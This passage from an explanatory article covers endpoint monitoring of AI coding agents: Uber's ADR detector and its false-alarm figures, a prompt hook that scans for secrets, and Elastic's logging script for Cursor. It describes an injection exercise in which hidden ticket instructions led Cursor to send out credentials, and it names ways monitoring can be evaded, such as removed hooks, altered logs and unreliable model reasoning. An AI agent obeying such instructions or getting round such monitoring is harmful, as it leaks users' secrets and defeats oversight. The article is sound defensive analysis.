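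With a detection rate of two in three, ADR is also likely to miss at least one of a persistent attacker's attempts. If someone makes three attempts and ADR has an independent two-in-three chance of detecting each, the chance that at least one goes unnoticed is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. The chance that at least one raises an alert is 1 − (1/3)³, or about 96%, so the security team would probably learn that something was wrong. In practice, the attempts wouldn't be independent, because an attacker who found a method that ADR misses could keep using it.

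Detection may also come too late to prevent damage, because the sensor runs hourly and an attack can finish long before anyone reads the alert. ADR found hundreds of passwords and keys that Uber employees or their agents had sent outside the company, but often too late to stop the leak. Uber therefore added a hook to Cursor and Claude Code that searches each prompt for secrets before it is sent. Of the 212 items the hook flagged, 206 were real secrets. It relies on fixed patterns and a measure of randomness, which work for passwords and keys but would not recognise a false memory.

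ADR raised no false alarms in 260 harmless sessions, but this doesn't rule out a false alarm rate of 1%, like that of the invented detector in the earlier example. At that rate, ADR would still have about a 7% chance of flagging none of the 260. The real rate may well be lower.

In daily use, analysts labelled 49% of ADR's alerts as false positives. Another 34% were genuine problems, and 17% were real detections of harmless activity, mostly by Uber's own security testers. Uber attributes many of the false positives to long, complex sessions, such as work on a large codebase. Uber doesn't give the total number of alerts, so readers can't calculate the share of harmless sessions that ADR wrongly flagged and compare it with the benchmark.

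One false alarm for each correct detection is good for endpoint security, and far better than the 111 in that example. However, the most frequent genuine problem at Uber was an exposed password or key, which is easier to recognise and far more common than a hijacked agent. The company's evidence that ADR can follow a hijacking comes from exercises. In one, a malicious email created a support ticket with hidden instructions that led Cursor to read credentials and send them out. ADR detected several stages of the attack.

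### Elastic's open alternative

A company can build part of this itself. Elastic has published the script, about 280 lines long, behind its audit of more than 13 million events from coding agents. The script runs whenever Cursor reaches one of 13 hook points, such as before a shell command or after a file edit, and writes a line to a log. Elastic's existing endpoint software then sends the log to a central database.

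The script never blocks anything. When Cursor waits for permission, the script approves the action before writing the log entry, so a logging fault can't hold up a developer. Cursor also continues by default if a hook fails. An administrator can make it stop instead, which makes sense for a hook meant to stop attacks, but then a broken hook can also stop legitimate work.

The log was useful for more than investigating attacks. Elastic learned from it that its employees' agents used over 300 MCP servers, 86% of which had only one or two users. Agents also constantly read the files where developers keep passwords and connection settings, so an alert for each read would be useless. Elastic suggests looking for unusual increases instead, such as 20 reads in an hour on a machine that normally has four a day.

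Because the log includes file paths, a security team could also search it for edits to MEMORY.md or SOUL.md. The team would learn when the agent changed the file but not what the agent wrote, since the log leaves out file contents.

### Trust, privacy and outside tests

Hooks and logs both depend on the harness to record the agent's actions accurately. Elastic acknowledges that a developer with administrator rights can remove its hooks, and that on a Mac the owner of a log can alter it before it leaves the machine. A computer where Cursor is active but sends no events is therefore worth investigating, though the cause is sometimes innocent. Elastic's first deployment appeared successful everywhere but collected nothing until users restarted Cursor.

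Uber records the model's reasoning, which can help an analyst follow a session. But the model produced that text, possibly under an attacker's influence, and it may not give the real cause of an action. The operating system's events provide a partly independent check. If the agent's record contains a harmless file edit but the sensor recorded an upload, the difference is worth investigating.

Products that record more also reveal more about the people using them. Prompts may include customer data, unpublished code or private questions. Uber keeps its records for 13 months, removes secrets where it can and gives only security staff access. Elastic collects less but still restricts access, because the log shows in detail how each engineer works. Elastic explained the system to employees before introducing it and reports no objections in principle.

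There is little independent evidence on how well the commercial products detect attacks. *Stopping Prompt Injection at the Endpoint* examined Defender's hooks without triggering a detection, and warns against treating the result as proof of coverage. The guide on jeffreyappel.nl shows Defender blocking a ready-made test prompt. This confirms that the hook works on that machine, but not that it would catch a new attack. One reader commented that they had turned everything on and the same prompt raised no alert.

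Uber has released ADR-Bench along with the code for its sensor and detector, so outsiders can check its results and could adapt the tasks to test other products. They would have to add cases for the attacks described here, because none of the benchmark's 17 techniques is specifically about skills or persistent memory.
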